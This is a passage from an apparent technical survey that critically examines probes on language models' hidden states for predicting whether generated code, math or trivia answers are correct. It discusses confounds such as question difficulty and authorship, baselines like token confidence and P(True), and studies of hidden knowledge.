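Both probes beat the constant guess for four models but do worse than it for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder, the two that solve the most HumanEval problems. Those two models succeed more often on HumanEval than on MBPP, so a probe that learned its cut-off on MBPP probably rejects too many programs. Neither study reports AUROC, so it isn't clear whether the probes also rank the programs badly.

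On DevEval, AUTOPROBE's accuracy is higher, at 76% to 87%, but 75% to 88% of the models' programs fail there. Averaged over the six models, its accuracy and the share of failing programs are both about 82%, so if the test tasks have the same mix as the whole collection, the probe is hardly more accurate than rejecting every program. AUTOPROBE did much better at predicting whether two static analysers, tools that scan code for known insecure patterns, would accept a program, with 82% to 91% accuracy against 53% to 74% for a constant guess. But such patterns are visible in the text, and a classifier that received only the code, processed by a small model called CodeBERT, reached 75% to 85%.

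Vu and colleagues also asked OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini to judge the programs. It was 91% to 97% accurate on HumanEval, far ahead of any probe, but only 70% to 87% on DevEval, where it could not see the rest of the project. The advantage of a probe is its speed, with OPENIA taking 0.6 milliseconds per program. The question of whether hidden states add anything to the model's own confidence or the visible text also arises outside code.

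The researchers report that OPENIA and AUTOPROBE both transfer across programming languages, but they tested the probes on problems that also appeared in training in other languages. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B wrote solutions to HumanEval problems in eight languages, and the researchers trained each probe on seven of the languages and tested it on the eighth. OPENIA's F1 score averaged about 0.75, with 0.88 for TypeScript and 0.67 for Python, and AUTOPROBE's averaged 0.80. The experiment doesn't show that the probes would work on new problems in a new language.

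### Directions from pairs of programs

Another approach compares a correct and a failing program for the same task. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because 5 and 7 are at positions 0 and 2. One model's program adds the odd numbers at odd positions instead and returns 1. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) reports that Code Llama 7B assigns this wrong program a higher probability than the correct one.

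To find a correctness direction, they paired each task's reference solution, which comes with the collection, with a failing program that a language model had written. They gave the model each program with its task description and recorded the hidden state at the last token. For each layer, they then computed

dᵢ = h(correctᵢ) − h(failingᵢ),

v = first principal component of the centred differences dᵢ − d̄,

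where d̄ is the average difference. The score of a new program is v·h, and a few labelled pairs determine which end of v means "correct" and which layer to use. This required very little data, with 15 tasks from HumanEval or 46 from BigCodeBench, a harder collection whose tasks call external libraries.

Over paired data, d̄ is the mean-difference direction. If every difference runs from the failing program to the correct one, centring by subtracting d̄ also removes the shift that all the pairs share. The direction v can then capture only how the pairs differ from one another, so correctness would show up in v only if its effect were stronger in some pairs than in others.

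The task was to pick the correct program from a set of four, made up of the reference solution and three failing programs, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. For HumanEval, the failing programs came from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. For BigCodeBench, they came from Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only the 457 problems that all three had failed were used. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, OpenCoder 8B and Code Llama 7B. The table gives the range of accuracies across these four models.

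| Method of choosing | HumanEval | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the code's tokens | 21–37% | 5–6% |
| Stated confidence, seven levels | 7–41% | 25–38% |
| Stated confidence, true or false | 7–27% | 24–41% |
| Direction from the same collection | 41–61% | 50–56% |
| Direction from MBPP+ | 32–40% | 26–48% |
| Direction from synthetic tasks | 26–63% | 12–33% |

Within each collection, the direction beat every competing method for all four models. The margin was 13 to 29 percentage points on BigCodeBench, and 9 to 26 points on HumanEval using the better of the HumanEval and synthetic directions for each model. Directions from other collections were less reliable. The synthetic directions come from 20 tasks for which a Llama model wrote both a correct and an incorrect solution. MBPP+ is a version of MBPP that uses GPT-4's failed attempts as the wrong programs. A direction works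 only for the model it came from, but that model can use it to score programs by any author.

Token likelihood's 5% to 6% on BigCodeBench is far below chance. The most likely explanation is that language models wrote the three failures, so the failures resemble what another language model would write, unlike the reference solution. A direction that responded to this difference, which is unrelated to whether the code passes the tests, would often choose the reference without representing correctness.

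### How much depends on the recipe

The same researchers had chosen the principal component, the last token and the wording of the prompt arbitrarily. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) varied all three with the same four models and two collections. They compared the principal component with the mean difference, and the last token with an average over the response's tokens. One prompt showed only the task and the program, and another asked the model to consider the amount of correctness in the code. A third, used only for fitting, told the model to write a correct or an incorrect implementation, which reveals the label. With three sources of training pairs, this made 576 configurations.

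The mean difference generally beat the principal component on both collections, as one would expect if centring discards part of the signal. No other choice had a consistently better option. The best place to read the hidden states differed between the collections. With a mean-difference direction and the plain prompt, averaging over the response gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, against 48% to 54% at the last token. On HumanEval, the last token gave 65% to 75% and the average 50% to 64%.

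The earlier study's best results for each model and collection ranged from 41% to 63%, so choosing another recipe can improve accuracy substantially. But the 71% to 77% is for the best of 24 recipes, as judged on the test tasks, so a user who had to pick a recipe in advance could do worse. Small changes to the prompt can also lower accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues first reproduced the earlier results, in which the original recipe scored 50% to 56% on BigCodeBench. When they assembled the prompts with the models' own chat formats instead, it scored 40% to 43%.

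The source of the training pairs mattered most on BigCodeBench, where it accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy. Averaged over all the recipes, directions from BigCodeBench's own pairs were right 52% of the time, those from MBPP+ 35% and those from synthetic tasks 22%. On HumanEval the corresponding figures were 50%, 43% and 42%. If the directions captured a general feature for correctness, their accuracy should not depend so heavily on which pairs the researchers used to find them.

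### Correctness or authorship?

Each pair from HumanEval, BigCodeBench and MBPP+ contains a reference solution and a failed program written by a model. The two programs can differ in algorithm, variable names and layout as well as in the error. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the mean difference keeps everything that systematically separates the two groups, including these incidental differences. Its advantage over the principal component could therefore come partly from detecting who wrote the program. So could the advantage of averaging over a whole program, which would capture its general style well. Authorship might also explain the high scores on BigCodeBench. The 2025 study couldn't rule this out, because the test always contained one reference solution and three model-written failures.

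In the 2026 study, Ribeiro and colleagues tried to remove these differences by making the failing program from the correct one. An automatic tool applied one small edit to each reference solution, such as replacing == with !=, changing a constant or deleting a statement. They kept only the edited versions that failed the tests, called mutants, which gave them 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. A solution and its mutant have the same author and nearly the same text, so the direction between them is very unlikely to encode who wrote the program.

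These directions separated new solutions from their mutants with 83.3% accuracy on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval. They were much less useful for choosing among the original four candidates. On BigCodeBench they were right 19.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from random choice, whereas mean-difference directions from the original pairs averaged 56.7%. Part of the failure came from picking the layer that worked best for mutants. When Ribeiro and colleagues instead chose the layer using BigCodeBench's own candidates, accuracy rose to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

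Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging an independent attempt. This is plausible because a mutant often contains a line that doesn't fit the code around it, whereas the function that checks for a sum of squares is coherent but solves the wrong problem. But the same result would also occur if the original directions had succeeded on BigCodeBench mainly by detecting the reference solution. The experiment changed both the authorship of the failing programs and the kind of error, so its results fit either explanation.

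A second version of the experiment gives some evidence against the authorship explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B rewrote mutants without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables, and Ribeiro and colleagues added these rewrites to the failing side of the pairs. The correct side still consisted of reference solutions, so the pairs with rewrites differed in authorship. If that difference were easy to detect, the new directions should have chosen the reference more often, but accuracy on BigCodeBench stayed at 19.0%. However, the rewrites keep the reference's algorithm, so they may carry little of a model's usual style. Ribeiro and colleagues infer that the direction does not depend on surface features, but this inference covers only the directions they fitted to mutants, not those from the original pairs.

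The results on HumanEval are more encouraging. Mutant directions identified the right candidate 47.6% of the time, nearly twice the chance rate and 5 points below the directions from the original pairs. Authorship can't explain this, so on HumanEval these directions must respond to something about the faults. However, the wrong candidates came from very small models, whose mistakes may be cruder and more like mutations than GPT-4o's.

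### Choosing among a model's own programs

A probe that ranks several programs written by one model for one task can't use authorship or task difficulty to tell them apart. Both groups propose using probes this way in practice. The model writes several programs, and the software returns the one with the highest score without running any tests.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues had each model write ten programs per task and used their directions to rank the programs. They report that their best variant improved pass@1, the share of tasks that a single attempt solves, by 21.3% on HumanEval. The best competing method, RankEF, is a separate model trained on the results of running thousands of programs, and it improved pass@1 by 17.7%. On BigCodeBench, the gain was 51.1%, compared with 32.5% for ordering the programs randomly.

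These large gains appear when a task counts as solved if any of the first few programs passes, not when only the top-ranked program counts. On BigCodeBench, OpenCoder solved 11.4% of the tasks in a single attempt, but the best direction's top-ranked program passed on only 8.4%. For Qwen, the figures were 7.4% and 7.1%. For OpenCoder, 21.0% of the tasks had a passing program among the top five. But trying five programs solves more tasks than trying one, whatever the order, so even a random order shows a gain of 32.5%.

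On HumanEval, choosing the program ranked highest by the direction from HumanEval's own pairs, rather than picking one of the same ten at random, raised the pass rate from 64.5% to 85.1% for Qwen and from 38.0% to 41.3% for Mistral. It made no difference for Code Llama and lowered the rate from 76.9% to 63.6% for OpenCoder. Qwen's gain only brought it back to the 85.1% it achieves with a single attempt, because Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues drew the ten programs with more randomness, which made them less accurate on average.

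On BigCodeBench, the direction from BigCodeBench's own pairs did worse than a random pick for all four models, although it had chosen the reference solution over model-written failures about half the time. The synthetic direction, whose training pairs had a single author, did better than random for three of the four. The authorship explanation predicts this pattern, but the models solve few of these tasks, so the synthetic direction's advantage over a random pick is three to eight tasks out of 367. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues found few of their comparisons statistically significant.

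OPENIA was trained on correct and failing programs written by the same model, so it could not learn to tell them apart by author. Bui and colleagues used it to choose among several candidate programs from each of three models. This raised the pass rate by one to six percentage points. For example, the rate rose from 63% to 67% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B on new tasks from the same collection, and from 22% to 24% for Code Llama 7B on DevEval.

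## How early can the outcome be predicted, and is the prediction only about difficulty?

A probe can often predict whether an answer will be right before the model starts writing it. Much of this early success comes from recognising which questions are hard for the model. The best evidence that early hidden states contain information beyond difficulty comes from one small model on one kind of logic puzzle.

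### What a question-only probe can know

The earliest place to apply a correctness probe is the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the question but before it begins to answer. If the model answers the same question ten times, its hidden state at that token is the same each time, so the probe gives all ten answers the same score. The probe can estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, but it can't tell the correct answers from the wrong ones.

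A probe whose score depends only on the question can still have a high AUROC. Suppose a model answers one easy and one hard question ten times each, and gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. The probe gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one. AUROC compares each of the ten right answers with each of the ten wrong ones, which makes 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, a right answer to the easy question scores higher than a wrong answer to the hard one. In one pair, a wrong answer to the easy question scores higher than a right answer to the hard one. The other 18 pairs contain two answers to the same question, which tie and count half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the probe gives the same score to right and wrong answers to the same question. It is also perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check would not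 reveal the problem.

Software could use a predictor of difficulty to send questions with low scores to a stronger model. But choosing the best of several attempts, or abandoning one that is going wrong, requires a signal that differs between attempts at the same question. A within-question comparison tests for this signal. A question-only probe always scores 0.5 on this comparison, because it makes the same prediction for every attempt at a question. The useful test for question-only probes is whether the hidden state predicts success better than the wording of the question does.

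### Trivia questions

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained question-only probes on six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model questions from TriviaQA, a public trivia collection, and recorded whether its single answer, written without randomness, was right. The probe is a mean-difference direction w, and a question's score is

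(h − μ)·w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the average hidden states of the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. The researchers chose the layer for each model on 10,000 trivia questions that they set aside for this purpose.

They then applied the trivia directions to five other sets of questions without retraining. Three sets ask for the country of a city, the birth year of a notable person and the winner of an Olympic gold medal, and the other two are simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") and GSM8K. They compared the directions with two other predictors. One was the percentage confidence the model gave when asked. The other was a logistic regression on embeddings, which are vectors that a separate OpenAI model computes to summarise a text. This regression used the question but not the tested model's hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the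 six models.

| Test questions | Trivia direction | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Bare arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

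On TriviaQA itself, the question text predicted success better than the hidden states for five of the six models, all but the 70-billion-parameter one. On new kinds of question, the direction in the hidden states usually predicted success better than both the question text and the model's stated confidence. However, the question text did better on medals for Qwen 2.5 7B, and stated confidence did better on bare arithmetic for the 70-billion-parameter model (0.91 against 0.84). On GSM8K, every method was close to chance.

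Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a signal about the model's own competence that goes beyond the meaning of the question. The transfer results support this, but the signal may be little more than familiarity. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores in the notable-people set were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Questions about famous people are easier for every model, so a stronger baseline would predict correctness from how often the other five models answer the same question correctly.

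Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. The researchers had counted these replies as wrong in training, but the questions that led to them scored even lower along the direction than questions the model answered incorrectly. The researchers suggest that the direction reflects confidence and that the model declines to answer only when its confidence is very low.

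The question text is a harder baseline to beat in some models than in others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares question-only probes with the best of four predictors based on features of the prompt, such as its words, length, topic and expected difficulty. On 784 factual questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than this baseline at predicting whether the answer would be right, which is within the variation between data splits. On the obscure facts alone, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate than the baseline. It beat the baseline by 7.4 points at predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer.

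For Llama 3.2 3B, however, the hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by 21 to 25 points on TriviaQA and another public collection. Most of this gain remained when Kazei excluded refusals from the evaluation. One possible reason is that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while the technical reports for the study's other two model families describe no such training. Kazei notes that few studies of correctness probes control for what the prompt alone predicts.

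### Programming tasks

For code, a probe can predict correctness well from the prompt alone. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first program will pass the tests. The probe reaches an AUROC of 0.88 for Qwen3-4B on 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems.

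The length of the prompt is one simple rival explanation, since it predicts the outcome with an AUROC of 0.66 by itself. To remove it, the study fits a straight line for each number h_d in the hidden state, predicting it from the prompt length L, and keeps only what the line fails to predict:

h̃_d = h_d − (α_d + β_d·L).

A probe trained on these remainders has an AUROC of 0.84, so length accounts for little of the original result. But length is a poor measure of difficulty. LiveCodeBench rates its tasks as easy, medium or hard, and a probe could do well by detecting a task's rating or the kind of algorithm it needs. The study controls only for length, and it covers a single model.

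### The first reasoning tokens

Probes can also predict correctness from the first few tokens of a solution. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and Llama 3.1 8B 1,500 problems from MATH, half from its two easiest levels and half from its two hardest. A linear probe on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. The best combination of solution length and uncertainty about the next token reached only 0.59 after eight tokens.

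Difficulty explains much of that 0.84. Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones. A predictor that used only this easy/hard split would have an AUROC of about 0.77, by the same arithmetic as in the two-question example. The probe scored 0.77 on the easy problems alone and 0.72 on the hard ones alone, so it also separates correct from incorrect answers among problems of similar rated difficulty. After 32 tokens, it scored 0.84 on the easy problems and 0.76 on the hard ones.

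David interprets the result as evidence that models track their own progress. But four tokens are too few for even one step of a solution, so nearly everything the hidden state contains about the outcome at that point must come from the question. Problems in the same half still vary in difficulty, and the model wrote only one solution to each, so solutions to the same problem can't be compared. David also stopped every solution after 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit. If unfinished solutions were labeled wrong, the probe may partly have learned to predict which solutions would be long.

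Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, also predicted the success of step-by-step solutions from hidden states, and their classifier did well even before the model generated its first token. Hidden states from later steps did not always improve the prediction, as one would expect if most of the signal came from the question. A classifier based on BERT, a small language model, did worse using only the generated text, and Afzal and colleagues think it relied on shallow features of the language. But hidden states also carry information about the question that the generated text may not repeat, so question difficulty could still explain why the hidden-state classifier did better.

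### Leaked answers and unfinished solutions

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used new data and a within-question comparison to test whether difficulty alone explains the prediction. This single-author preprint gets its main results from Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model whose weights are not public. Ouro is a looped model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token, so a probe can use hidden states from each pass. Kirin uses "operational proto-introspection" to mean only that a probe can extract information about how the computation will end, and does not claim that the model uses this information.

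Most of the experiments use synthetic logic questions, which give facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A program works out the reference answer. The model answered each question four times with some randomness, so many questions had both right and wrong answers.

Earlier versions of the study applied the probe to the text before the model's final answer line and described the result as a prediction made before the answer. On 680 questions, adding hidden states to surface features such as length and token confidence raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.76. Kirin then audited the answers to 510 of those questions and found that 56% already stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning above the final line. On those answers, the probe may be assessing a conclusion that is already in the text.

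On GSM8K, Kirin also cut each text just before the first appearance of the reference number, to hide the solution from the probe. Wrong answers often never contain that number, so where the text ended depended on the label the probe was meant to predict. Many labels also reflected the length limit rather than the model's ability. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that contained a readable result were correct. In a sample of 2,400 answers, the original procedure had marked 747 correct ones as wrong.

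### Before the model states an answer

For a cleaner test, Kirin generated answers to 599 new logic questions and gave the probe hidden states from only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer. Text rules fixed before the data existed excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion within those tokens. This left 412 test answers, 45 of them wrong. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence over the same tokens, a gain of 0.243 (95% confidence interval 0.129 to 0.365).

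Prompt length and the number of rules the proof requires predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.686, without any hidden states. Adding them to the baseline reduced the gain from the hidden states to 0.073, with an interval that includes zero. Because this check came after the first result, Kirin fixed a new analysis in advance and ran it on 1,164 more questions, all requiring three or four rules.

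The new baseline uses token confidence and six features of the question: its length, its proof depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option is correct. The correct option would be unknown for a new question, but Kirin included it because the hidden states contain information about it. The table gives the AUROCs on 735 test answers, 59 of them wrong.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
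| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

The question features predict correctness about as well as the hidden states do. Combining them adds 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109, which counts as unresolved under the advance plan. The result also depends on how the software divides the questions for cross-validation. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random orderings.

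### Two answers to the same question

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question gives a clearer result, and difficulty can't explain it because it is the same for both answers. In the second set of questions, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 test pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. A rerun that scored every answer with a probe not trained on its question gave 71% for 237 pairs. However, the 73 pairs come from only 43 questions, and Kirin ran the larger analysis after seeing the first result.

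The probe seems to detect haste. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer states its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe chose the right answer in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others. Kirin takes this as consistent with the model hurrying towards a wrong answer. If so, the signal describes the particular attempt, as a within-question signal should, but it might not appear in tasks where wrong answers are no more hurried than right ones.

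GSM8K appears to be such a task. The timing of the answer there hardly distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones, and the probe chose the right solution in 53% of 253 pairs, with an interval that includes chance. For a related checkpoint, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the figure was 57% on 102 pairs of answers to the logic questions, which is also not clearly different from chance. Fewer than half of that model's answers reached a conclusion within the token limit, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether the signal is absent.

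The haste is also visible in the text. A simple classifier based on word and character sequences, given the prompt and the same 48 tokens, chose the right answer in 75% of the 73 pairs, and a fine-tuned language model, DeBERTa, did so in 72%. Neither result differs measurably from the probe's 74%.

### Attempts to use the early signal

If an early probe detected something that controls the outcome, changing the hidden state along the probe's direction might make the model answer better. Kirin tested seven ways of choosing a direction, including the probe's own weights and the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. None consistently raised the success rate. The most elaborate attempt used a small module trained by reinforcement learning to alter the hidden states. On 12 held-out tasks, the model succeeded 48% of the time with this module, 46% with a change of the same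 size in a random direction, and 44% with no intervention.

These tests are weak because several used only six tasks, most of the changes to the hidden states were very small, and the directions came from older probes instead of the one trained on the first 48 tokens. The failure therefore doesn't show that the early signal has no causal role. Lihao Sun and others, whom Kirin cites, studied longer reasoning and reported gains from steering. They also found that the hidden states of right and wrong solutions look alike in the early steps and diverge only in the late ones.

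Using the early signal to decide which answers to accept worked no better. Once the model had finished all four answers to a question, the early probe added nothing measurable to a prediction based on how many answers agreed, their length and confidence, and the question features. The probe's remaining advantage is that it is available sooner.

### Which early results survive a control for difficulty

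Kirin's result on the logic questions is the only early prediction that holds when comparing answers to the same question, and no one has reproduced it on another task or model. David's probe works within each half of MATH, and the question-only probe for Llama 3.2 3B clearly beats Kazei's prompt features. Both controls are weaker than comparing answers to the same question, because questions in the same category, or with similar wording, can still differ in difficulty for the model.

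The only control the LiveCodeBench result has passed is one for prompt length. The look-ahead probe of Zhang and colleagues has not been tested with a control for difficulty. Such a test would require several attempts at each problem, some right and some wrong, and would compare the probe's scores for them at the same early point.

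## Do hidden states contain anything about correctness that the output does not show?

Hidden states often predict whether an answer is right better than the model's own confidence does. For math and code, though, there is little evidence that they contain more information about correctness than a similar model could work out from the same text. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reported that a model's hidden states may identify the right answer while the model keeps writing a wrong one. The phrase "know more than they show" can mean at least four things, and each needs a different experiment.

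| Claim | Experiment it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe beats token confidence | Score the same answers with the probe and with the best summary of the token probabilities |
| A probe beats the model's stated confidence | Ask the model about each answer, and compare how well its replies and the probe rank the answers |
| A probe beats any reader of the same text | Give a text classifier, or a probe on another model's hidden states, the same text and training labels |
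| Hidden states favour a right answer that the model rarely or never writes | Collect many answers to one question, add the right one if it is missing, and check whether a score based on hidden states puts it first |

For finished answers in math or code, hidden states can't contain anything about correctness that no reader could work out from the output. Whether a solution is correct depends only on the problem and the solution, so a capable enough reader can find out by solving the problem. OpenAI's o4-mini came close to being such a reader on HumanEval, where it judged short programs far more accurately than any probe. The claim that hidden states contain more than a reader can find is therefore worth testing only against readers of about the same size as the model.

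Predicting success before the model has answered is different, because the question alone doesn't determine whether this particular model will get it right. A hidden state is computed from the text and the model's weights, so any information in it that other readers of the text lack must come from the weights. For example, the weights determine whether the model can recall a certain fact. Researchers call such information "privileged information" or "privileged knowledge".

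### The hidden state at the answer

Orgad and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten collections of questions. The models wrote answers of any length, without random sampling. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the correctness of the answer depends only on "Hartford", so the researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the exact answer. They used a language model to locate the exact answer in each response.

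The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA and on a math collection (not the MATH competition problems). For token confidence, it shows the best of four ways to summarize the logits of the answer's tokens, which was always to take the lowest. For P(True), it shows the better of two versions.

| Predictor | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, math | Llama, trivia | Llama, math |
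|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token written | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On math, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.92 for Mistral and from 0.82 to 0.95 for Llama. The probe at the answer also beat both kinds of confidence in every comparison, though its lead over token confidence varied from 0.04 to 0.21. These AUROCs pool answers to different questions. A probe at the end of the question, which can detect only how likely the model is to succeed, scored 0.72 to 0.77, so some of the lead may come from recognising hard questions.

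The probe's lead mostly disappeared when Orgad and colleagues applied it to a dataset it wasn't trained on. Most transfer scores were above 0.5, partly because the researchers counted a reversed ranking as a success, but few beat token confidence on the same dataset. The exceptions were mainly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of trivia questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific representations of truthfulness instead of a universal one.

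### Error types and repeated sampling

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether hidden states show what kind of mistake a model tends to make. They had each model answer every TriviaQA question 30 more times with random sampling, and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. For instance, a question was "consistently incorrect" if the same wrong answer made up at least half of the samples, and "many answers" if the model gave more than ten different ones. Separate probes then predicted each category from the hidden state of the one answer the model gave without random sampling.

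These probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88 on questions the model refused to answer, 0.81 to 0.88 on questions it usually got right, and 0.84 to 0.90 on questions it answered in many different ways. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for consistently incorrect answers and 0.61 to 0.68 for questions where one right and one wrong answer competed closely. Detecting scattered answers with a probe is useful because it avoids repeated sampling, but sampling would also reveal the scatter. A hidden signal would be most valuable for repeated wrong answers, where the probes performed worst.

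Orgad and colleagues also found evidence that a model encodes right answers that it rarely gives. For each question, they selected whichever of the 30 sampled answers the probe scored highest. This improved the accuracy of Mistral 7B Instruct on all three collections they tried: TriviaQA, the math problems and Winobias, a test of how models resolve pronouns. It made little difference on trivia questions that the model mostly got right. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories where the model mostly gave one wrong answer, alternated between two answers or gave many different ones.

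Those gains look larger than they are, because the categories depend on whether the model's answers were correct. In the mostly incorrect category, the most common answer is wrong by definition and the right answer appears at least once. Majority voting fails on every such question, so any rule that tends to avoid the most common answer will beat it. Orgad and colleagues compared the probe with a random choice, a majority vote and the answer generated without random sampling, but not with choosing by token confidence or P(True). The experiment therefore doesn't show that hidden states were needed to find the right answer.

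### The model's own margin between yes and no

Later work questioned how much of the extra information is missing from the output. P(True) is already close to a linear probe. When a model must answer YES or NO, the log of the ratio between the two probabilities is

m = (w_YES − w_NO)·h,

where h is the final hidden state and w_YES and w_NO are the weights that convert it into scores for the two words. If the model is restricted to those words and picks the likelier one, it answers YES whenever m is above zero. A trained probe differs in that it can use an earlier layer, a better direction or another cut-off, and only the first two require access to hidden states.

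Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this with logic problems in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer*. They gave a model numbered premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 candidates were valid, and the other half differed from the valid conclusion by one edit that changed its meaning, such as a reversed polarity. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on forms of argument that were absent from its training.

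Without any training, the margin m ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.887. But every margin was positive, on average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new cut-off on other forms of argument, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt gave about the same accuracy, mostly by shifting the margins back towards zero.

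The probe's lead was much smaller in larger models. Its AUROC was 0.989 for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, while the margin's was 0.979 and 0.980 respectively. These gaps, of 0.010 and 0.008, are barely distinguishable from zero. So on this task, most of what looked like hidden knowledge was available from the output probabilities without relying on the model's own cut-off.

The same pattern appears with medical questions. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) gave four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters a question and an answer, and asked whether the answer was medically correct. A probe on the last token of this prompt beat both the uncertainty of the model's output and the agreement between repeated samples by 6 to 11 AUROC points, but matched P(True).

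P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.60 and 0.62 on the math problems of Orgad and colleagues. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so a wrong cut-off can't explain these low scores. The explanation is probably where each study applied its probe. Villuri and Mishra used hidden states from a prompt that already asked for a verdict, so the probe and the model's verdict drew on the same judgement. Orgad and colleagues used hidden states from while the model was writing its answer, then asked for a verdict separately. Small models may be bad at giving that verdict, whatever information their hidden states contained while they were writing.

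Some evidence suggests that a model's internal assessment can differ from its stated one in math. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trains one probe to predict a model's knowledge of whether a problem is solvable and another to predict what the model says about it. Both probes work, but their directions are dissimilar, which suggests separate representations. However, two probes can also have different directions because they suppress different irrelevant features, as in Marks and Tegmark's example of answer length.

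### Right answers that a model never writes

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the most exact definition of hidden knowledge. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method S for scoring answers. For a question q, with a set A of right answers and a set B of plausible wrong ones,

K_q(S) = share of pairs (a, b), with a from A and b from B, for which S(q, a) > S(q, b).

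The full definition averages this over phrasings of the question. Knowledge is perfect, written K* = 1, if every right answer scores above every wrong one. A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

This compares answers to the same question, so neither the question's difficulty nor a bias towards YES can produce a high score. It is also a stricter test than error detection, in which a probe may reject an answer because it detects that the model is unsure, without any information about which answer is right.

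Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label a musician records for or who wrote a book. Such questions have one clear answer that is hard to guess. Each model answered every question 1,000 times with random sampling and once without, and a separate language model marked the answers. For the 64% of questions where the reference answer was missing, they added it to the set of answers. They used one phrasing per question. The external methods were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

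The internal method was a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer. It was trained on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly without random sampling, each paired with one of the model's wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues chose questions the model probably knew the answer to so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than known questions from unknown ones.

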